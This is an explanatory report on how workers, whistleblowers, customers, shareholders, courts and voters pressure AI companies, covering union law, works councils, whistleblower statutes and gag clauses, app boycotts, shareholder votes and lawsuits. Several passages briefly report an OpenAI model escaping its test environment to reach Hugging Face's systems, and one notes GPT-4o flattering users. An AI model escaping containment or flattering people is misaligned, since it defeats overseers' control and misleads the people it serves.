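Some of Google's American employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021. It is a minority union, which represents only the people who choose to join. American employers have to bargain with a union only if most workers in a bargaining unit support it, so Alphabet can refuse to negotiate with this one. To win recognition through the labour board, organisers normally need signatures from 30% of a unit and then a majority of the votes cast. That would be very hard in a company with staff in dozens of offices. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical jobs are unionised, against 10% in other industries.

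A minority union also has advantages. The organisers didn't have to win an election before starting work, and could admit the contractors who test products or label data for other firms. The union can collect dues, give advice and keep a campaign going after the first organisers have left. The Act protects joint action by its members as it does by anyone else.

WIRED reports that the union has negotiated agreements for Google's contractors, though Alphabet does not recognise it. Contractors often work in small groups, where a majority is easier to reach, and the firm that employs them may have to bargain even if Google doesn't. But a larger company can still refuse to bargain, as Google did after a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join the union in 2023. Google argued that the staffing company Cognizant was their only employer.

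The union has not stopped a military contract. The rally it held in July 2026, which Stan mentions, was about job protections. The union may be more useful for keeping petitions going and supporting people who get into trouble than for negotiating with Alphabet. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* describes AI and immigration enforcement as new reasons for Silicon Valley staff to organise, so membership could grow.

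### Works councils in Europe

In several European countries, employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. German councils have particularly strong rights over technology. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if they cannot agree. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been entitled to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

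These rights have limits. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to block the use of ChatGPT at a manufacturer. Employees used the chatbot through their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they typed and had no new means of monitoring them. Dutch councils have a right to advise on important new technology. If the employer rejects the advice, it generally must wait a month before going ahead, and the council can challenge the decision in court.

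Staff can also request a European Works Council if their company has at least 1,000 employees in the participating countries, including at least 150 in each of two of them. Management must inform and consult the council about matters that affect staff in more than one country, but the council has no veto.

A works council at Google's German offices could not use its strongest rights to stop Google from selling Gemini to an army, because those rights concern technology that an employer uses on its own staff. The council at a customer's workplace may have more control. If a German hospital wanted to use Gemini to measure how quickly its nurses worked, the hospital's works council could withhold its agreement or insist that managers not use the results to discipline anyone. It would not need help from Google's engineers to do this.

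## Whistleblowing and restrictions on speech

Someone who knows about a dangerous use of AI can act alone by telling a manager, a public authority or a journalist. Employment contracts often restrict what that person may say, although whistleblower laws limit how an employer can punish them for speaking.

A contract can restrict speech through a confidentiality clause, which forbids disclosing information such as a model's code or a customer's name. It can also include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even if every fact behind it is already public.

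### Reporting to a manager, a regulator or the press

The legal conditions usually get stricter as the information travels further from the company.

An employee who reports internally normally needs only a reasonable belief that the information reveals a breach of the law or, under some laws, a serious danger. The employee can report to a manager or anyone at the company with authority to investigate. Such a report rarely breaches confidentiality, and the law may forbid the employer to dismiss or demote the employee for it. A weakness of internal reporting is that the person who receives the report may have approved the project.

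A report to a regulator usually requires the same reasonable belief, but it must go to an authority the law recognises. A confidentiality agreement generally can't prevent such a protected report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact it about possible breaches of securities law. The regulator still needs some power to act on what it learns.

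American whistleblower laws seldom protect private-sector employees who go to a journalist. British law may protect them if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true and are not acting for personal gain. They normally must have told the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances. European Union law generally expects people to report to an authority and wait three months before going public, unless the public is in imminent danger.

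Classified work is harder to expose. British law does not protect whistleblowers if the disclosure is itself a crime, and leaking classified information is a crime in the United States too. An engineer who sees a troubling use of a model on a classified network would normally have to report it to an official with the right clearance, such as an inspector general.

Employees can also leak anonymously, as the sources for the reports on Microsoft and Unit 8200 did. They then rely mainly on not being identified.

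### Dangers that break no law

Many American whistleblower laws followed financial scandals, and they protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that this leaves out some of the most serious risks from AI. They give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from its test and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them, because a weak test environment is not necessarily illegal.

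The gap is even wider in disputes over military use. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a supplier's staff may find a use appalling but have no breach to report. An engineer could disclose that an agency was using the model unlawfully, but would first need to know what the agency was doing and how its lawyers justified it.

Employees of federal contractors are a partial exception. A 2013 law protects them if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing connected with a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar law covers the Pentagon's contractors, but not work for the intelligence agencies. A court might decide that "public safety" does not include the safety of foreigners in a war zone. Neither law protects disclosures to the press.

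### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned as part of their pay. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the Vox report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it. Within a week, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the promise was mutual.

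OpenAI retreated because of press coverage, without a court order. But such a clause can deter people even if the company never enforces it. A person deciding whether to speak about a safety problem had to consider that they might lose most of their savings, and many may have stayed silent.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them were anonymous. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because regulators had yet to address many of the risks. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

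- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
- to create an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most controversial, because it would leave employees to judge when the other routes had failed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, also wrote to Altman in 2024 about reports that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, according to his office. The following year he introduced the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers.

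### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind had a similar clause in at least some British employment contracts. The clause attracted little public attention until October 2026. Sofia Liguori broke it when she resigned and criticised the company's military work. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but the risk of a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies was different.

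Colleagues then checked their own contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. Some feared it would stop researchers from warning the public about the systems they build. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no clause as restrictive at any other frontier lab.

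International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that Google had amended the clause so that new hires would no longer face the restriction after leaving, but had not changed existing contracts. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the company was "looking to" amend the older contracts retroactively. By early December, Google had not publicly confirmed that it had done so.

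Employees have good reason to want the clause amended, as well as Google's promise not to enforce it against people who have left. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract term if people have relied on the promise, but the company may be able to withdraw it for the future by giving notice. The promise also gives little protection to a current employee who wants to speak publicly.

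British law overrides part of the clause. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot prevent someone from making a protected disclosure, even after they leave the job. Protected disclosures include information that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But the Act protects disclosures of information, not opinion. An engineer who revealed that a targeting system often mistook ambulances for military vehicles would have a reasonable claim to protection. Liguori's remark in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that she was "so disgusted by Google" would be hard to defend under the Act.

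### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law with whistleblower rules written for frontier AI. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its protections depend on the employee's job and the danger they want to report.

SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to FindLaw. These incidents include deaths after a model escapes control and some thefts of model weights. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read the phrase broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team. As a result, employees may not know whether they qualify until after they speak out.

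Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The danger must meet all of these conditions:

- It could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage.
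- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- The model would be helping someone to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The law therefore does not cover a danger to exactly 50 people, or a model that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people on different days. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so it is almost useless to an engineer who objects to a lawful Pentagon project, however many people might die.

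All employees, covered or not, are protected if they report a violation of the law. LawAI considers this a real improvement because SB 53 makes new kinds of conduct illegal. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If their executives make a materially false statement about those risks, any employee who reports it to the authorities is protected.

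Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company has to update the person who reported every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter. If the report accuses one of those directors, that director does not receive it. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone whose identity leaks after an honest but poorly founded report may therefore have no claim under this law.

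An employee who sues must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. Such an order could matter more than compensation several years later. The state's fine is $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

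Early drafts of California's AI safety law would also have covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The final amendment removed them. Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* also criticises the law's remedies as unclear and likely to make lawsuits long and expensive.

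### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law is broader, though it was not written for AI. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to even one person can meet this standard. Whistleblowers must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

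The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Since August 2026, people who report such breaches have had a clear right to protection. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Employers with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. If a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

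The EU whistleblowing directive protects reports of breaches of law, not reports of dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach. This could extend protection to more reports about ordinary products, but it does little for disputes over weapons, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

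### The federal bills

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. It has not become law. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists it as before the Senate's health and labour committee, where only one of the 23 members had co-sponsored it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report it to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The text published by Congress forbids threats, harassment and blacklisting as well as dismissal. A whistleblower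 who won a retaliation claim could get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and other compensation.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls for Congress to pass the bill but finds several weaknesses in it. The most important may be a phrase that protects a warning of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond". The whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence.

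They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly. If a company dismissed an engineer who earned $250,000 a year and had $1.25 million in unvested shares, double back pay after a year without work would be $500,000, less than half the value of the shares. Courts have not settled whether the engineer could recover the rest. The bill also does not protect foreign staff whose employer threatens their visas.

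Whistleblower protections can also exclude people who test a model for an independent organisation, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. These testers may discover that the developer has misrepresented the results. Gitau and colleagues compare this gap with one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress extended the act's protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

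In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A rival House draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections but would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It could therefore displace parts of SB 53, depending on the final wording. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from that draft, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

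### A contractor and a lawful launch

Suppose a contractor tests a chatbot before release and finds that it sometimes recommends dangerous combinations of medicines. The company has met every legal requirement it knows of and plans to launch next week. The contractor tells a manager, then a public authority, and loses the contract. Suppose also, for each law in the table, that the work took place where that law applies.

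| Law | Is the contractor covered? | Is a lawful danger covered? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, including SB 53 | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Only a catastrophic risk, and only for covered employees | No protection |
| New York | Yes | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Protection, if they told the company first or had an accepted reason not to |
| Britain | Usually, if they do the work personally and are not running a separate business | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger | Probably protection, if they chose the right authority |
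| European Union | Yes | No, but a reasonable belief that there is a breach is enough | Protection if they reasonably believe that the launch breaks the AI Act or another relevant EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Protection if the company ignored the warning; uncertain if it added a disclaimer |

California law would not protect the contractor even as a member of the safety team, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the list of catastrophic risks. If the contractor had gone to a newspaper, neither New York law nor the federal bill would have offered protection. The British and European laws might have, but only if the contractor met their extra conditions.

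### The companies' own policies

Company policies can go further than the law. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The company offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and recognises that staff may contact government agencies. In the same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to provide a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or revealing that the clause existed. Google says it has internal channels for concerns about safety and responsibility, according to Radar Digital, but DeepMind's older contracts still contain the lifelong clause.

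As written, Anthropic's promise is the closest of these to what the "Right to Warn" signers requested. But it concerns safety, and a company could argue that an objection to a particular customer is a political complaint. Anthropic's managers can also rewrite the policy, as they have done several times.

An internal hotline is also less useful when the chief executive made the decision being reported. Google's leaders would learn nothing new if an engineer reported that the company had sold Gemini to the Pentagon. A hotline works better for facts that senior people do not know, such as a skipped safety test.

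### A dismissal at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior executive responsible for product safety policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults, and had raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections.

OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Employers have to investigate complaints of discrimination, including those about people who have criticised the company. An employer that wanted to remove a critic could also use such a complaint as a pretext.

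In a legal claim, she would have to show that her objections counted as a protected report before motive became relevant. That would be difficult because sexual content for adults is generally legal, and the risks she described would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. She might have had a stronger case if she had reported a suspected breach of child-protection law.

If the objections had been protected, she could have used the timing to argue that they contributed to the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues propose a rule that would presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could rebut this with records showing, for instance, that the complaint came first and that the company had treated similar cases the same way. The rule would help people with little access to company documents, but it could also make a company hesitate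 to discipline someone who deserved it.

OpenAI postponed adult mode and, according to press reports in March 2026, shelved it indefinitely. Staff and investors had reportedly become uneasy about it. The executive's objections may have contributed to that unease, but no public evidence shows that they changed the decision.

### Security, trade secrets and the right to criticise

Companies have serious reasons for secrecy. A researcher who published a model's answers to prove that it could help make a pathogen might cause the harm they wanted to prevent. Details of a company's security could help a spy steal its models, and a rival could save months of work by learning how it trained them. Staff may also write less candidly about risks if they expect their messages to appear in a newspaper.

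These are strong reasons to restrict what people publish, but much weaker reasons to restrict what they tell a regulator in confidence. Since 2016, US law has given immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But the immunity does not clearly cover disclosures about dangers that are legal.

Companies also sometimes claim secrecy where the public has a strong interest in the information. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first written around 2019, Katyal (2026) notes that American courts have refused to let defendants examine the code of software used to help convict them. She sees whistleblower protection as one way to expose harms that companies conceal by treating information as proprietary. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his non-disclosure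 agreements to reveal how Cambridge Analytica had collected the data of some 50 million Facebook users. Official inquiries followed his disclosures.

Security and trade secrets don't justify a lifelong non-disparagement clause, because a confidentiality clause can protect a model's weights and a customer's data while still letting a former employee say that a military contract is wrong. An employer can reasonably ask current staff not to attack it in public because they represent the company, but that reason largely disappears when they leave.

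### Evidence from fraud and from reward programmes

Most research on whether whistleblowing works concerns fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards help, though healthcare fraud may also be easier for staff to recognise.

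In 82% of the whistleblowing cases with a named employee, that person said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

A 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43% of about 1,900 frauds, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. Many of the frauds, however, were thefts from the employer, which managers have good reason to stop. The SEC's reward programme covers a wider range of corporate misconduct. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the agency collects in cases that bring penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2 billion to over 400 people.

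Internal reports seem to help too. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million reports to company hotlines. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. The reports may have helped managers fix problems earlier, or companies that encourage staff to speak up may be better run in other ways.

Evidence on fraud whistleblowing is a poor guide to whistleblowing about lawful uses of AI. A fraud investigator can compare the accounts with the money and impose a fine, part of which can go to the person who reported the fraud. An official who learns about a dangerous but lawful product may have no power to stop it, and there is no fine from which to reward the whistleblower. The closest equivalent to fraud in AI is a false statement about safety, which California's SB 53 lets any employee report. The state's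 attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

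## Pressure from customers, shareholders, courts and voters

Most people who object to a use of AI don't work for the company that supplies it. They can stop paying for the product, vote any shares they own, sue, or press lawmakers to ban the use. These methods differ in how much they can cost the company, how fast they work, and how precisely they can specify what has to change.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

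News of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon broke on the night of Friday 27 February 2026. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the market-research firm Sensor Tower, found that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775% that day. From Saturday until 3 March, uninstalls ran at about three times their average for the previous month.

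Many people tried Anthropic's Claude instead. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude rose from 124th in the American App Store in late January to first that weekend, displacing ChatGPT. By Monday it was the most popular app on all types of phone in the United States (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

These figures overstate the damage. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but Lee found only 2% fewer than a week earlier, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend lull. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and OpenAI has not published how many people cancelled. By June ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active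 users* (2026). Its share of the AI assistant market had dropped to 46.4% by the end of May, according to Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the* (2026), but rivals were also improving their products.

Even so, OpenAI had reason to worry, because it could not know that weekend how many subscribers would leave. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would lose that much revenue in a year if about 833,000 people paying $20 a month cancelled, and they would be less than 2% of the roughly 50 million subscribers the company had reported in February.

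On 2 March OpenAI announced a stronger surveillance clause. The boycott probably contributed, although staff were protesting at the same time. The boycott was fast, but people cannot propose wording by deleting an app, whereas critics who had read the published clauses could point to a specific gap. OpenAI announced no comparable change to the clause on weapons.

### The return of GPT-4o

Customers had won a clearer victory over OpenAI the previous summer. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT without warning, including GPT-4o, which many users found warmer than its replacement and some treated as a companion. Users complained on social media and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The next day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and they had access to it again within a week.

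The customers could see exactly what had changed, and they all wanted GPT-4o back. OpenAI still had the model, so restoring it required little except computing power. OpenAI also needed nobody else's consent, whereas changing the Pentagon contract required the Pentagon's. But about six months later, in February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

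Customers do not always press for a safer product. GPT-4o was known to flatter people and agree with them. This was part of its appeal, but it soon became an issue in a lawsuit.

### Shareholder proposals on military and surveillance uses

Under current American rules, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years can put a proposal to its annual meeting. People who have held shares for less time need a larger stake. The proposals usually ask for a report, and most are advisory, so directors may ignore even one that passes. But a high vote can embarrass the directors and make large investors less willing to re-elect them.

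The table lists recent votes on how customers use these companies' products. The Microsoft figures are totals the company published. The Amazon figures come from PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*, an entry in an investor network's database, and the Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

| Company and year | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour |
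|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its checks stop customers from using AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records | 27.5% |
| Amazon, 2025 | An independent assessment of how the board oversees human rights risks from AI | 10.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on whether AI sales, including to Israel and US immigration agencies, fit its own AI policy | No vote |
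| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on how gaps in oversight could let its products assist surveillance, profiling and targeting | 6.0% |

In June 2025, Alphabet's shareholders rejected three proposals on AI risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The human rights proposal concerned targeted advertising rather than armies or police, and received 14.3% support, according to PRI.

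Support for the Microsoft proposal on customer misuse was unusually high for a first attempt. The proposal had 58 co-filers and the backing of Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, GeekWire reported. A rival adviser, Glass Lewis, opposed it. Microsoft had cut off services to Israel's Unit 8200 before the vote, so the vote could not have caused that decision. The filers have submitted the proposal again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, criticizes Microsoft's published summary of its Unit 8200 review for not disclosing whether the Israeli military used the stored data to choose targets in Gaza.

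The Alphabet proposal cited Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. According to *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), its backers wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the proposal. Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures were transparent enough. Two Jewish organisations, the Anti-Defamation League and JLens, objected that the proposal singled out Israel.

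### How founders' votes change a result

Another proposal at the same Alphabet meeting would have given every share one vote. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on it, including abstentions, and 3.85 billion (31.1%) were in favour. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and a few others hold shares with ten votes each, which together carry 8.36 billion votes. If they all voted against the proposal, 95.9% of the other 4.01 billion votes were in favour.

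Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, so this figure is an estimate. The true figure cannot be higher, but it would be lower if some holders of ten-vote shares supported the proposal or did not vote. Even if Page and Brin opposed it and every other holder of ten-vote shares supported it, about 74% of the outside votes would have been in favour. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) likewise concludes that most independent shareholders wanted equal votes at both Alphabet and Meta.

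The proposal on surveillance would have failed even without the founders' votes. The same calculation raises its support from 6.0% to 18.5%, so most outside investors did not support it either. Average support for proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis.

Palantir may be an exception. In June 2026, 13% of shareholder votes supported a proposal from a congregation of Catholic sisters that the company assess and report on how its products affect human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which supported the sisters, estimates that the proposal won 56% of the votes from outside investors. This estimate too assumes that every insider voted against the proposal, so the majority could disappear if a few of them abstained. Palantir still refuses to produce the report. The sisters first filed the proposal in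 December 2025 and filed it again in October 2026, so a second vote is unlikely before the middle of 2027.

Companies can also keep a proposal off the ballot. Under the SEC's rules, a proposal that shareholders have considered at least three times in five years generally needs 25% support at the latest vote to return. In 2024 a proposal on Amazon's contracts and human rights received 16.8%, and in 2026 the company used that result to exclude the proposal in the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026). The SEC used to check whether such exclusions were justified but has largely stopped. It now wants to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave the matter to state law and company bylaws, according to its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026).

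### Lawsuits over chatbots

On 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's return, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with the model. They argued that ChatGPT was a defective product that was designed to foster dependence and lacked adequate protection for users in danger. Besides money, they asked for an order requiring age checks, parental controls and regular audits.

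OpenAI denied responsibility for the death. But on 29 September it introduced parental controls, which let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. It did this without a court order, in response to the suit, the publicity around it, and new questions from politicians about children and chatbots.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product-liability claims that concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That November the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also investigating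 by then, so Garcia's lawsuit was only one of the reasons for the change. The company settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, without disclosing the terms.

A court order is rarely necessary for a lawsuit to change a product. A company may act early to limit bad publicity, reduce future claims or look responsible to a jury. If a case reaches judgment, the court can award damages to people the product has harmed, impose civil penalties if a law provides for them, and issue an injunction, which forbids or requires particular conduct. A court can sometimes issue an injunction before trial if waiting would cause serious harm. An injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what it must do, so "make the chatbot safe" would be too vague, while "verify users' ages before allowing these conversations" might not be.

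A legal settlement can restrict who a company sells to. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups sued Clearview AI, which had built a facial-recognition database from billions of online pictures, under an Illinois law that requires consent to collect biometric data. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to the database and agreed not to serve police or other public bodies in Illinois for five years. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. The case took two years and depended on a law that gave individuals the right to sue.

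On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face that July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. A state can seek measures to protect the public without showing the personal injury that a private plaintiff usually must. If California wins, a judge might require OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or submit them to outside checks. But the suit concerns how OpenAI tests its models, so a win would not necessarily affect which customers it serves. California had more direct leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted the state's attorney general not to oppose the company's restructuring.

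### The pauses on facial recognition

Over four days in June 2020, three large companies restricted sales of facial recognition. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial-recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its product, Rekognition. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

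The immediate cause was the wave of protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May, but campaigners had been building the case for two years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made errors on up to 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. That year the ACLU ran pictures of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people in police photographs. Amazon's staff petitioned against selling it to police. In 2019 a shareholder proposal to stop sales to governments won 2.4% of the vote, and one to study the risks won 27.5%.

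The companies also lost little by refusing. Microsoft said it had no such sales to American police, and the business was tiny for Amazon and IBM. The police could not punish these companies the way the Pentagon later punished Anthropic.

The pauses have mostly lasted, but they have gaps. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have lifted its restriction. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its hosted OpenAI models for facial recognition. IBM's position has weakened most. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to work on the British government's biometric system, which includes face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Amazon's pause covers police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with exceptions for purposes such as finding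 missing people. It does not prevent Amazon from hosting other biometric systems. According to the excluded proposal in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, Amazon hosts one for Homeland Security that uses AI to process information about immigrants.

Congress never passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. Police could also buy from Clearview and other specialists that had announced no pause.

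### Local bans and data-centre ballots

A city can forbid its own police to use a technology, whoever sells it. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other cities followed. In Portland, Maine, voters strengthened the city's ban in November 2020 and gave people a right to sue over violations. Such a law is more precise than a boycott because it can specify the technology, the users and the exceptions. But it applies only to local agencies, and politicians can reverse it. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and relaxed it in 2022, when residents were worried about crime.

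On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures restricting the construction of data centres rather than the uses of AI. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and its only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

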